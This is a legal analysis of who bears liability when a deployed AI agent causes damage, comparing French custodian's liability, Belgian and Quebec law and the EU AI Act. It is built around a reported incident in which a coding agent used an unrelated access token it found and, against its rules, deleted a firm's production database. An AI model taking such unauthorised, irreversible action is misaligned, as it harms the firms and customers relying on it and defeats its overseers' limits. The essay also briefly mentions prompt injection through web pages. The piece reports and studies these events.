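# Who has custody of a deployed AI agent when developer, deployer and user share control

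## What developers, deployers and users each control in an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools, such as files, web services or payment systems. Several parties are usually involved. A developer trains the underlying model and releases it or offers it as a service. A deployer builds the model into an agent, gives it tools and instructions, and puts it into service, although sometimes one firm builds the agent and another runs it. A user gives the agent a particular task. When an agent causes damage, a court may have to decide which of them pays, and legal systems differ in how much the answer depends on control. In French law, whoever has custody of a thing must pay for the damage it causes, and French courts have sometimes split that custody between two parties. Whether such a split suits AI agents depends first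 on what each party controls in practice.

An incident on 24 April 2026 involved all of these parties and a cloud company. PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records, was using Cursor, an AI code editor with a built-in coding agent. Cursor was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access token (a string of characters that works as a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the cloud company that stored PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held the production database, which contained the rental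 firms' live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had asked for it. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Abdelwahab, agrees on these essentials.

Railway kept the recent backups in the same volume, so Crane at first believed they were lost too, and PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment service kept billing them.

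The data loss turned out to be temporary, because Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. ABC News's Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but was still waiting for a definite answer 30 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. The deletion still caused a weekend of disrupted trade and emergency work, and Crane did not put a figure on the disruption or the work.

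The rental firms' contracts with PocketOS may determine much of what it owes them. The motorists at the counter, who were also harmed, had no contract with anyone who made or ran the agent. As third parties, they have to rely on the general law of civil liability.

### The layers of an agent

An agent is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that the developer sets through training. A model on its own only produces text. Other software turns that text into action, and Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, calls this software by its common name, scaffolding. The scaffolding works in a loop. It sends the model the task, the standing instructions and a list of available tools; the model writes a request to use one of them; the scaffolding carries out the request and sends back the result; and the model writes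 its next step. The legal researcher Warthon, in *Agentic AI*, counts tool access, memory, the planning loop, permissions and guardrails as parts of this software around the model. In the PocketOS deletion, one turn of such a loop sent Railway's servers a command containing the token and the volume's identification number, and the servers carried it out as they would have for a human programmer.

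Different parties hold different layers, and several layers have more than one holder.

| Layer | Who sets it | Who can change it after release | Who can stop the agent there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, by training | The developer while it hosts the model; otherwise whoever holds a copy of the weights | Whoever hosts the model, by refusing requests |
| System instructions | The firm that builds the agent; the firm that runs it often adds its own | Both, at any time | Nobody with certainty, since the model may not follow them |
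| Tools | The builder, the firm running the agent, and the outside services that the tools reach | All three | The builder or the running firm, by removing a tool; the outside service, by rejecting a call |
| Permissions | The firm running the agent, from the options that the outside service offers | Both | Either, by cancelling the credential |
| Memory | The builder decides what the agent stores; use fills it | The builder, and often the user | Nobody directly: erasing memory alters later steps but does not halt a run |
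| Approval steps | The builder designs them; the running firm or user switches them on; an outside service can add its own | All of them | The person whose approval the agent needs |
| Task | The user | The user, during the run | The user, by interrupting |

PocketOS's experience supports the entry on instructions. The agent was working under Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules, which included a ban on destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent generated a list of the rules it had broken. The list is fair evidence that the model had received the rules, but it is a poor guide to why the model broke them. Crane concluded that system prompts are advisory and that the services an agent calls have to enforce the rules.

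Permissions were the most disputed point. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete production data. Crane believed every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab answered that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had access to the whole account. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much power. PocketOS chose the token and left it on a disk, and Railway designed the options PocketOS chose from, so either company could have prevented the deletion on its own.

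Approval steps were missing at two points. According to Crane, Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and a "Plan Mode" that limits the agent to reading until a person approves. Crane does not say in the post whether PocketOS had that mode switched on, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by 30 April. At Railway, a person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same instruction directly had no undo period. Documentation described such deletions as permanent, and a Railway employee pointed to it in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's volume, deleted on 13 April.

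Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions made by programs would also stay reversible for 48 hours, and cited the incident as the reason. Railway had not trained the model, built the agent or set its task, yet within about a week it removed the worst consequence of this kind of error for all its customers. Any scheme that divides responsibility among developer, deployer and user must also include a fourth party, the outside service on which the agent acts.

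The user's power to interrupt also deserves some scepticism. Nearly every coding agent has it, but it was of very little use when there were only nine seconds to act. People control an agent mostly through what they arrange before the run starts.

### Hosted models, published weights and in-house agents

How much the developer controls after release depends on how it supplies the model. PocketOS's agent used a hosted model, which means the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and the agent sends each request there and receives text back. The developer can retrain or withdraw the model, filter requests, or close a customer's account. It knows much less about the systems the agent is connected to. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools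 in a particular setting. Anthropic could have trained Claude to be more cautious about deletion in general, but it had no way to know that a token on one PocketOS machine gave access to the production database.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The developer can publish an improved version but cannot repair or recall copies already downloaded, or stop an agent that runs on one. The firm that runs a copy controls every layer in the table except the original training and whatever outside services control.

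In the remaining arrangement, the developer runs its own agent. Users can still steer the agent, even when they control none of its settings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude manage a small vending business in its offices, choosing stock and setting prices. Anthropic controlled the model, instructions, tools and permissions. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version performed much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

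### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on artificial intelligence, already names these roles. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Gardhouse and colleagues accordingly distinguish model providers, system providers and deployers. Under their scheme, Anthropic is the model provider, Cursor is the system provider and PocketOS is the deployer, while Railway fits none of the three roles. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, also labels PocketOS the deployer. In the AI industry, however, "deployer" often means the firm that builds the agent.

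Under Article 25, a deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. "High-risk" covers safety components of certain regulated products and uses in eight listed areas, among them education and the administration of justice. A business that set a general office agent to rank job applicants would become a provider by changing the agent's intended purpose, because recruitment is on the list.

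The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system. Under the amended text, which the Council of the EU (2026) adopted with the European Parliament, it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Under a separate paragraph, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and services must agree in writing on what information and access the provider will receive. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models must comply even if they publish the weights.

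None of this applies yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case law firm alert, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) and postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Even then, an agent that edits code for a car-rental program would not obviously count as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 leave some doubt, since they would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms.

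The Act also has a different purpose from civil liability. It sets out what firms must document, test and disclose, and exposes them to fines if they fail to do so. Fines imposed by the EU's AI Office go into the Union's general budget. The Act does not determine who compensates a victim, although a court applying another body of law may treat a breach of the Act as a sign of carelessness.

### Fault, strict liability and four possible answers

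Under fault-based liability, one of the two basic forms of civil liability, a person who causes harm pays only if they behaved worse than they should have, and the victim normally has to prove it. A motorist stranded by the PocketOS deletion would need to show, for instance, that PocketOS was careless to leave a powerful token in a file, or that Cursor was careless to let its agent use the token without approval. Interface describes a "many hands" problem, in which several firms each contributed a layer of the system and a victim may struggle to prove that any one firm's conduct caused the harm.

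Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even after taking every reasonable precaution. The victim must still prove the damage and its link to the thing or activity for which the law makes someone answerable. The dispute then shifts from carelessness to which party the law holds liable, which is why control over the layers matters so much to the French doctrine and to some competing doctrines.

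Four rules could determine who pays when an AI agent causes damage. Under divided custody, the party that controlled the source of the damage, whether the agent's internal make-up or its use, pays even if no one proves it was at fault. Under a single-operator rule, the law designates one party that controls the agent's operation and benefits from it. That party pays the victim first and may then claim against the others. Under product liability, the manufacturer pays if its product was defective, which in EU law means less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under common-law negligence, a party pays if it owed the victim a duty to take reasonable care and caused the harm by failing to take it.

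## When the custodian of a thing must pay for the damage it does

The French Civil Code of 1804 based civil liability on fault, but it also contained a clause, now the first paragraph of Article 1242, that made people liable for damage caused by things in their custody. Wagner (2012) explains in *Custodian's Liability*, an encyclopedia entry on the doctrine across Europe, that the drafters meant the clause only to introduce the next two articles, on animals and defective buildings, and not as a rule on which a victim could sue. Thiry (2024) notes in *La responsabilité du fait des choses au sens large*, a study of the Belgian version of the rule, that almost everything a person could have in custody in the farming society of the time was an animal or a building. For most of the nineteenth century, anyone harmed by any other kind of thing had to prove that somebody was at fault.

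### A boiler, a lorry and a stolen car

Machines made fault hard to prove. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, decided *Teffaine*, a case about a mechanic killed when a towboat's boiler exploded. The trial and appeal courts had traced the explosion to a faulty weld, but according to Vergès (2014), in *Risks and Uncertainties of Scientific Innovations in French Liability Law*, nobody could prove that carelessness had caused it. The court therefore treated the forgotten clause as a ground of liability in its own right. Wagner reads the decision as presuming the employer's fault, which would have left the employer free to prove the opposite, while Vergès sees a new strict liability that took its final shape only in 1930.

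*Jand'heur* was decided that year, after a lorry had seriously injured a pedestrian. The court held that custodians could no longer escape liability by showing that they had taken proper care. They had to prove a chance event, force majeure or some other external cause. Some writers had wanted to limit the rule to dangerous things, and others to things that move without a person guiding them. The courts rejected both limits, as Delebecque recounts in *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, a university course on the subject.

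In *Franck*, decided in December 1941, the court settled that the custodian of a thing is the person who has the use, direction and control of it. A thief had taken Dr Franck's car and run a man over. The theft had deprived Dr Franck of the car and of any chance to supervise it, so he was not its custodian, and the victim was left with a claim against the thief. Denizot (2026), in *La responsabilidad del propietario por el hecho de sus cosas*, calls this the material conception of custody, because it depends on who actually has hold of the thing. On the rival legal conception, custody follows ownership.

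None of these accidents would come under the clause today. Parliament gave injured workers their own scheme in 1898, and a 1985 law, the *loi Badinter*, covers accidents involving motor vehicles. Wagner therefore describes the clause as a fall-back that applies where no special statute does. It covers new kinds of accident that no legislature has yet considered, and harm by an AI agent could be one of them if software counts as a thing.

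### What the victim must show

Suppose for now that it does. A victim who relies on Article 1242 must first have suffered damage, and in principle any damage qualifies. The motorists stranded by the PocketOS deletion lost time and money but were not physically injured, and the wording of the clause does not exclude such losses.

The victim must then identify a thing. It may be movable or immovable, moving or at rest, and the Cour de cassation has accepted the floor of a flat as one. It need not be dangerous or defective, which distinguishes the French rule from product liability and from most foreign rules derived from French law.

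The thing must also have played an active part in the damage. This is usually easy to show when a moving object strikes someone, but courts require more when the object was at rest. Delebecque describes a shopper who tripped over a concrete kerb ten centimetres high, which its owner had painted white against dark tarmac. The claim failed in 2012 because the kerb was in good condition and in a normal place. By contrast, after several years of contradictory rulings, the court decided in 2005 that a pane of glass is abnormal if it shatters when someone walks into it.

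A decision of November 2023 went further and held the custodian of a banister liable because of the banister's abnormal condition, even though it had not caused the victim's fall. A seven-year-old boy had fallen from the fifth floor of a stairwell and hit his head on the end of the banister at the bottom, where a bare metal rod stuck out because nobody had replaced the ball that normally covered it.

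An AI agent that deletes a database clearly has an active role. The PocketOS agent broke its instructions, so a victim should easily be able to describe its behaviour as abnormal. The banister case suggests a second claim, against Railway. A court might consider the lack of an undo period in Railway's storage system an abnormal condition that made the damage worse, even though the system did not start the accident. This comparison works only if a storage service counts as a thing in Railway's custody.

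Human intervention does not necessarily break the link between the thing and the damage. Vergès reports a case decided in 2000 in which nitric acid spilled onto fertiliser in a warehouse and started a fire. Firefighters moved the melting fertiliser to a neighbouring field, and it polluted the field. The court still held liable the company that owned the acid and the fertiliser.

### What the custodian can say in defence

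To escape liability, the custodian has to prove an external cause, which French courts have traditionally required to be outside the custodian's sphere, unforeseeable and impossible to resist. In *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), a bottle of cider exploded in a shop and injured an employee. The appeal court dismissed her claim because she was the only witness to say that the bottle had burst by itself. The Cour de cassation quashed that judgment because the danger lay in the bottle and the victim did not have to prove where the explosion came from. By the same reasoning, a custodian could not plead that an AI model is unpredictable, because the unpredictability comes from the model itself.

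Interference by an outsider is a more promising defence, though courts apply it strictly. In a 2016 decision that Delebecque discusses, a passenger had tried to climb back onto a departing train after the doors had closed. The court held that this was not force majeure, because the railway met such behaviour regularly and could have prevented it, for instance with staff on the platform. In 2018, the court accepted the defence where third parties had attacked passengers. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page that an agent will read would also be an outsider. But firms that deploy agents know about such attacks and can limit what an agent can do after reading a page, so their position looks closer to the railway's in 2016.

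The victim's fault normally reduces the compensation without eliminating it. If PocketOS itself sued as a victim, a court could reduce its compensation because it had left a powerful token in a file, but this would not affect the motorists, who had done nothing wrong. A custodian also cannot argue that the victim knowingly accepted a risk, since the Cour de cassation ruled out that defence in 2010. Wagner notes that if someone else also caused the loss, that person and the custodian are jointly liable to the victim and settle their shares afterwards.

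### Owners, borrowers and employees

The law presumes that the owner is the custodian. An owner who denies it must prove that custody had passed to someone else, usually with a contract such as a lease or a deposit. Even a contract may not be enough. A farmer who pays to graze cattle in another person's field is still the custodian of the cattle, although the farmer does not control the land.

Denizot argues that the courts recite the *Franck* test and then do the opposite. In a 2020 case, an eleven-year-old boy visiting friends with his mother found a blank-firing pistol in their cellar and injured himself with it. The owners were in roughly Dr Franck's position, since the boy had the pistol in his hands and they did not know he had found it, but the court still treated them as its custodians. In another case, a man bought a ladder for a woman, took it to her home and fell off it while hanging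 curtains. The court treated her as the ladder's custodian even though she had never touched it.

Delebecque offers a more charitable explanation, that owners remain custodians as long as they can still control how others use the thing. The owners of the pistol could have locked it away. It is harder to see what the woman could have done about the ladder, and Denizot's view that liability in practice follows ownership fits that case better. Denizot does not regret this result, arguing that an owner who creates a risk should bear it and is also the obvious person to insure it. Denizot quotes the jurist Geneviève Viney, who sees custodian's liability above all as a way to designate who must take out the insurance.

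The presumption that the owner has custody is awkward for AI agents, because the firms that run them often license the software or pay for access to a hosted model instead of owning it. If the developer counts as the owner, it would have to prove that custody had passed to the deployer. Under Delebecque's formula, this would be difficult for a hosted model, over which the developer keeps some control, and much easier for a model whose weights it has published.

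Courts have been more willing to accept that custody has been transferred when the person holding the thing is a professional, such as a jockey and trainer in charge of a horse. This would favour treating a business that deploys an agent as its custodian. Denizot objects that relying on professional status indirectly reintroduces fault, because it assumes that an expert could have prevented the damage. Denizot argues that strict liability depends only on whether a person was in a position to use, direct and control the thing, not on how well they had mastered it. The Cour de cassation's *Gabillet v. Noye* (1984) supports this view. A small boy fell from an improvised see-saw with a stick in his hand and put out a friend's eye. The court held that he was the stick's custodian, and that the lower court did not need to ask whether he was old enough to understand what he was doing.

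However, an employee who handles a thing under orders is not its custodian, because the employee does not act independently. In *Meyer v. Société Zuber, Riéder et Cie* (1937), the Cour de cassation based an employer's responsibility for employees on the right to give them orders about how to do their work. An employee under that authority uses the thing on the employer's behalf, so the employer keeps direction and control of it. If an engineer at PocketOS starts an agent as part of the job, any custody that comes with the user's role belongs to PocketOS.

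A firm can keep custody of a thing without directing each step of its operation. When the steamship *Lamoricière* was lost and the representatives of a dead passenger sued, the state shipping service that operated the ship was its custodian. A translation of the decision from the University of Texas School of Law shows that this was so despite the captain's power over what happened on board. A captain at sea makes many decisions that no one ashore could review in time, and so does an agent in the middle of a run. The comparison is limited because the captain was a person in charge of the ship, whereas the agent would be the thing in custody.

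### One custodian at a time

Custody normally belongs to one person. This follows fairly naturally from the test, since someone who takes orders lacks independent control and someone who has handed the thing over no longer controls it. Having a single custodian also suits insurers and victims, who need to know whose policy should cover the damage.

Courts make an exception when several people hold the same powers over a thing together. Delebecque gives the example of a group of minors who started a fire by throwing their cigarettes on the ground. In 1984 the Cour de cassation treated them as common custodians of the cigarettes. Two firms that jointly operate an agent might be in a similar position. The developer, the deployer and the user generally are not in that position, because they control different layers of the agent. Some French writers and judges have dealt with such unequal powers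 by dividing custody between a thing's structure and its behaviour.

### Whether software is a thing

All of this assumes that an agent made only of software is a thing, and the Belgian legislature has decided that it is not. Belgian judges built custodian's liability on the same Napoleonic clause in 1904, but from the start they required the victim to prove a defect in the thing. Article 6.16 of the new Belgian Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2025, keeps that requirement and covers only corporeal things. The custodian is liable without fault for damage due to a defect, and a thing is defective if one of its characteristics makes it less safe than people may legitimately expect in the circumstances. The custodian is whoever has a power of direction and control that is "non subordonné", meaning not subject to another person's orders, and the article presumes that this is the owner.

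The original proposal did not include the word "corporeal". According to Thiry, members of parliament added it to make clear that the article excludes claims, securities, information and software that is not part of a physical object. In a University of Liège master's thesis, *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, Meunier (2026) therefore concludes that the article does not cover purely software-based AI.

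Parliament may have misread the case law it believed it was restating, above all a 1972 decision of the Belgian Cour de cassation. That case was about a detention centre, and the alleged defect lay in a combination of buildings, equipment and services that depended on human work. The court held that such a combination was not a thing in someone's custody, and did not have to rule on computer programs. Thiry reports that several writers read the decision differently from parliament, and regrets that the reform missed the chance to deal with digital technology.

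The decision is still relevant to AI agents because a hosted agent is also a combination of equipment, software and a service that people maintain. A court that followed the 1972 reasoning could therefore refuse to call the agent a thing without asking whether software is corporeal.

France nearly adopted the same restriction. The Ministère de la Justice's *Reform Bill on Civil Liability* (2017), presented that March, would have made people strictly liable for damage caused by "corporeal things" in their keeping. It would also have written much of the case law into the Code, including the *Franck* test and the presumption against the owner. If a moving thing came into contact with the person or property harmed, the law would have presumed that the thing played an active role. Otherwise the victim would have had to prove that the thing was defective or that its position, state or behaviour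 was abnormal.

The bill has not become law. Knetsch (2022) observed that the government seemed to have made the reform a low priority and had chosen ordinary legislation, which takes longer than the ordinances it had used to reform contract law. According to Denizot, the wording on things in a person's custody had still not changed by July 2026.

The present French text therefore refers only to "things". The ministry's addition of "corporeal" is weak evidence that the existing word is wider, since a legislature may add the word merely to confirm what it takes the law to be already, as Belgium's did. A better argument for the wider reading is that French courts have consistently refused to distinguish between things the rule covers and things it does not, and neither Wagner nor Delebecque mentions a French equivalent of the 1972 decision. On the other side, every object in the decisions that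 Delebecque collects is physical, from glass panes to firearms. The French jurist Valérie Depadt classes intelligent robots as things because they are not persons, but a robot usually has a body. On this evidence the question is open in France, and a court that applied Article 1242 to an agent made only of software would be doing something new.

### Hardware, electricity and gas

Supporters of that step can reply that software always runs on something physical. Some Belgian writers argue that intangible goods often exist in a physical medium, and that people can direct, supervise and control a program much as they can a machine. Belgian law also has the concept of a complex thing, a sound object that becomes defective because it contains or carries another one, such as a road with a pool of oil on it. Thiry is confident that Article 6.16 still covers complex things, although the text does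 not mention them. A server that runs a dangerous agent might count as a complex thing.

Treating the hardware as the thing meets the requirement that it be corporeal, but is likely to identify the wrong custodian. The PocketOS deletion involved at least three sets of hardware: a PocketOS machine, the servers that hosted the model, and Railway's servers. The law presumes that each owner is the custodian of its own machines, yet the owner of a rented data centre may not know what its customers' software is doing. The servers also worked as they should. The argument works much better for a delivery robot or an industrial arm, where the software and the machine are supplied together and one party usually runs both.

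Belgian writers have long counted electric current and gases among the things to which the old clause applied, so a thing need not be a solid object with a clear outline. But current and gas are physical phenomena that can burn or suffocate a person directly. The Belgian Code now defines corporeal things as those that the senses can perceive and that people can measure instantaneously. Electricity, which a meter can measure, fits that definition in a way that a set of instructions does not. The comparison shows that software should not be excluded merely because it isn't a solid object, but it gives no positive reason to include software.

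A functional argument seems stronger than either of these. The *Franck* test depends on use, direction and control, and people can use, direct and control software. If the clause is meant to make people pay for accidents caused by the things they use, it matters little whether those things are physical. French judges could adopt this reasoning without any change to the Code, but in Belgium the new text prevents it.

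### Quebec's rule on autonomous acts

Under Article 1465 of the Civil Code of Quebec, the custodian of a thing must compensate for injury caused by its "autonomous act", unless they prove that they were not at fault. Vermeys (2018), in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, remarks that this wording seems tailored to AI agents. Vermeys reasons that AI agents must be things because they are not persons, and that they are also property, the term the Code uses, because people can own them.

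The word "autonomous" makes the rule hard to apply to software, because Quebec writers have traditionally tied it to movement. They ask whether the object caused the injury without direct human intervention and through its own mobility or dynamism. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian meets this test, but a chatbot that defames someone may not, because it does not move. Vermeys answers that "dynamism" can mean an active role in causing the injury, and that judges and writers added the idea of mobility, which does not appear in the article. Courts may also apply a statute to inventions that came after it if its purpose and wording allow. This reading is persuasive, and it would bring software-only agents within the rule.

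Vermeys is less confident that anyone has custody of such an agent. The French jurist Jean Carbonnier wrote that a custodian must be able to supervise and master all the elements of a thing, perhaps including its internal secrets. A user usually cannot inspect the agent's code. The analogy with electricity suggests looking past the user to the programmer, but a system that keeps learning comes to act in ways its programmer cannot foresee. Nobody would have custody of the agent if custody required the mastery Carbonnier described.

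French case law points to a less demanding standard. The child in *Gabillet* did not have to understand the stick to be its custodian, and according to Denizot a custodian need only be able to use, direct and control the thing. Belgian judges likewise treat custody as a power that the custodian need not be exercising when the damage occurs. A deployer that can withdraw an agent's tools, narrow its permissions or shut it down has that kind of power, even if the deployer cannot explain any particular output. The objection that nobody understands the model is therefore much weaker against custody of the whole agent than against custody of the model's inner workings.

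The larger weakness of Quebec's rule is the defence it gives custodians. Vermeys expects them to prove fairly easily that they were not at fault, because a reasonably careful person can't be expected to master a neural network. Victims of an agent made only of software can therefore bring a claim more easily in Quebec than in France, but the custodian can also avoid liability more easily.

### Where custody can apply as law

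When an agent controls a physical machine, custodian's liability can apply directly in France, Belgium and Quebec, unless a special statute displaces it. Victims must prove a defect in Belgium but not in France, and in Quebec the custodian can escape liability by disproving fault. When the agent consists only of software, as in the PocketOS deletion, Quebec's Article 1465 probably applies. France's Article 1242 could apply if the Cour de cassation extended it, and Luxembourg might then do the same, since its courts follow the French decisions closely. In Belgium, custody of a software agent can only be an analogy, as it is in Germany and England, which have no custodian's liability. Legislators in these countries could use the test of use, direction and control to decide which firm should answer for an agent, but a victim such as a stranded motorist could not sue on that basis.

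## How French courts divided custody between structure and behaviour

A carrier who delivers a gas cylinder decides how to lift it, where to stack it and when to hand it over, but cannot see inside it. Only the firm that made or filled the cylinder is likely to know whether the metal has weakened or the pressure is too high. Yet under the *Franck* test of use, direction and control, the carrier could easily be held to have custody and have to pay if a hidden flaw made the cylinder explode.

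The law presumes that owners are the custodians of their things, so if a customer buys the cylinder and is injured when it explodes, the victim and the person liable are the same. According to Delebecque, judges divided custody to avoid this difficulty, because they wanted to hold the manufacturer liable and under the ordinary test the owner was liable instead.

### Goldman's theory

The French jurist Berthold Goldman proposed dividing custody in his 1946 doctoral thesis and returned to the idea in a 1961 essay. He argued that custodians are liable because they have power over a thing and could have kept it from doing harm. But a thing may do harm because of how someone handles it or because of its internal make-up, and the same person does not always control both. Goldman therefore gave custody of behaviour to the person who handles the thing, and custody of structure to the person who can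 control its internal make-up, usually the manufacturer. Under this theory, a court must find out whether the damage came from the thing's handling or its make-up before it can decide who is liable.

Delebecque illustrates custody of behaviour with someone who throws an oxygen cylinder at another person. The cylinder's composition has nothing to do with the injury, so the thrower pays. If the same cylinder bursts in storage because of a bad weld, the manufacturer pays, even if it sold the cylinder years before.

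That last result fits the *Franck* test rather badly. The test concerns powers a person has when the damage occurs, and a manufacturer that has sold a cylinder can no longer open it, repair it or decide where it goes. Delebecque argues that the manufacturer has the power to control how the thing is made and keeps that power despite the sale. But the manufacturer used that power on the cylinder that exploded only once, when making it. Custody of structure is therefore closer to responsibility for an earlier choice than to control in the ordinary sense, at least when the maker has no further access to the thing.

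### The liquid oxygen cases

The Cour de cassation took up the idea in a dispute over cylinders of compressed oxygen. The gas company L'Oxygène liquide had sent the cylinders to a customer by carrier, and one exploded during delivery and injured people. The appeal court cleared the company, reasoning that custody had passed to the holder along with the cylinder.

On 5 January 1956 the Cour de cassation quashed that judgment. It held that custody depends on use of the thing and on the powers of supervision and control over it. Because of the special nature of these containers and the way the company had packed the gas, the appeal court should have asked whether the holder, beyond having physical possession of the cylinder, could supervise and control all its elements.

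A second appeal court reheard the case and held L'Oxygène liquide liable. The company appealed, but the Cour de cassation upheld the decision on 10 June 1960.

The 1956 judgment did not contain Goldman's terms, but its reasoning was very close to his theory. It left open whether the custodian of structure should be a thing's maker or its owner, because L'Oxygène liquide both supplied the gas and kept an interest in the cylinders as their owner. Later courts gave different answers. According to a note on French law as of October 2004, published with the English translation of the Cour de cassation's decision in *Pouyanne*, the custodian of structure may be the owner, the manufacturer or, more rarely, someone else.

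### What happens when nobody knows why the thing exploded

An explosion tends to destroy the evidence of its cause. If the victim had to prove that the cause was inside the thing, dividing custody could leave the victim worse off, because the manufacturer and the handler could each blame the other.

*Pouyanne v. Volcker*, the 1981 cider-bottle case, dealt with this problem by relieving the injured employee of that proof. Volcker, which had supplied the cider, claimed an indemnity from B.S.N., the bottle's maker, and from the wholesaler that had delivered the bottle.

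The judgment referred only to the "custodian". The accompanying note interprets this as the custodian of structure, which explains the result, because the bottle was already in the shop and Volcker was no longer handling it. The note draws a general rule from the case. When a thing has a dynamism of its own and nobody can establish exactly why it caused harm, the law presumes an inherent defect, and the custodian of structure is liable unless it proves otherwise. The custodian could do so by showing, for instance, that somebody had dropped the bottle or left it next to a heater.

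The presumption helped the employee but did not settle which company had custody of the structure. Cider creates the pressure that the glass has to contain, so the supplier and the bottle-maker each had some claim to be the custodian. The Cour de cassation did not rule on how the three companies should share the loss, and sent the case to the appeal court in Toulouse.

### Things with a dynamism of their own

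French courts divided custody only for things with a dynamism of their own, which roughly means things that can do harm through some internal force, such as pressure or a chemical reaction, without anyone setting them in motion. *Overview France*, a guide to French product liability from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, lists exploding bottles, gas canisters and aerosols as the classic examples. Delebecque adds imploding television sets. The legal scholar Simon Whittaker, whom the guide quotes, observes that in practice the thing has usually exploded or has been flammable or corrosive.

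The courts refused to divide custody of medicines in 1972 and 1977, and of a supermarket trolley in 1999. The trolley decision is easy to explain, because a trolley normally goes where someone pushes it. The medicine decisions are harder to explain, because medicines act inside the body through their composition, which the patient can neither see nor change. If the only aim were to protect people from dangers they cannot detect, medicines would be an obvious case for custody of structure.

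The same difficulty arose when the family of a smoker named Gourlain sued the cigarette manufacturer, Seita, arguing that it had kept custody of the structure of its cigarettes. On 20 November 2003 the Cour de cassation rejected the argument because cigarettes have no internal dynamism. A cigarette's contents make it harmful, but it does nothing until somebody lights it and inhales the smoke, so harmful composition is not enough to establish custody of structure.

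The decision also requires an internal defect, though the wording is awkward. In the English translation, the division applies to things with a dangerous dynamism of their own, or with an internal dynamism and an internal defect. One could read this as requiring no defect when the dynamism is itself dangerous. Delebecque requires both a dynamism and a hidden defect in every case, which fits better with the court's evident wish to keep the category small. A victim who benefits from the *Pouyanne* presumption would not have to prove the defect, but the custodian of structure could escape liability by disproving it.

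A case about animal feed shows how the idea can work outside manufacturing. In November 1995 the ship *Sea Baron* unloaded soya meal in La Réunion, 3,000 tonnes for the company Provico and 5,130 tonnes for another, Urcoopa. The local chamber of commerce was short of space and, with the owners' agreement, stored both lots together. Provico's meal, which was lower quality, fermented in the summer heat until it began to burn, and it spoiled the rest. Provico argued that it had not yet taken delivery and that the chamber had custody. The appeal court disagreed in 1999 and held Provico liable.

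The court reasoned mainly from ownership. It found that the chamber stored the meal but did not have its use, direction or control. Farnocchia (2001), in *Note sous Cour d'appel de Saint-Denis de La Réunion, 5 octobre 1999*, argued that the chamber would have seemed the natural custodian under the ordinary test, and that the division between structure and behaviour explains why it was not. On this explanation, custody of structure went to Provico, which owned the meal but had neither produced nor stored it. The court added that Provico, as a professional grain trader, must have known how poor-quality meal behaves in a hot warehouse, so its ability to foresee the danger seems to have mattered as well as its ownership.

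If Provico's meal had burst into flames instead of smouldering, Urcoopa would have had to prove fault under a law of 1922. *Les régimes spéciaux de responsabilité délictuelle du fait de certaines choses*, a chapter conclusion from a French university course, recounts that parliament passed this law after the Cour de cassation made the custodian of some barrels of resin pay for damage in and around Bordeaux's railway station. Some of the things with the most obvious dynamism of their own can therefore fall outside strict liability when they catch fire.

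### When one person has both kinds of custody

According to the 2004 note, even when custody of a thing can be divided, French courts generally assume that the person who has custody of its handling also has custody of its structure, and they separate the two only in exceptional cases.

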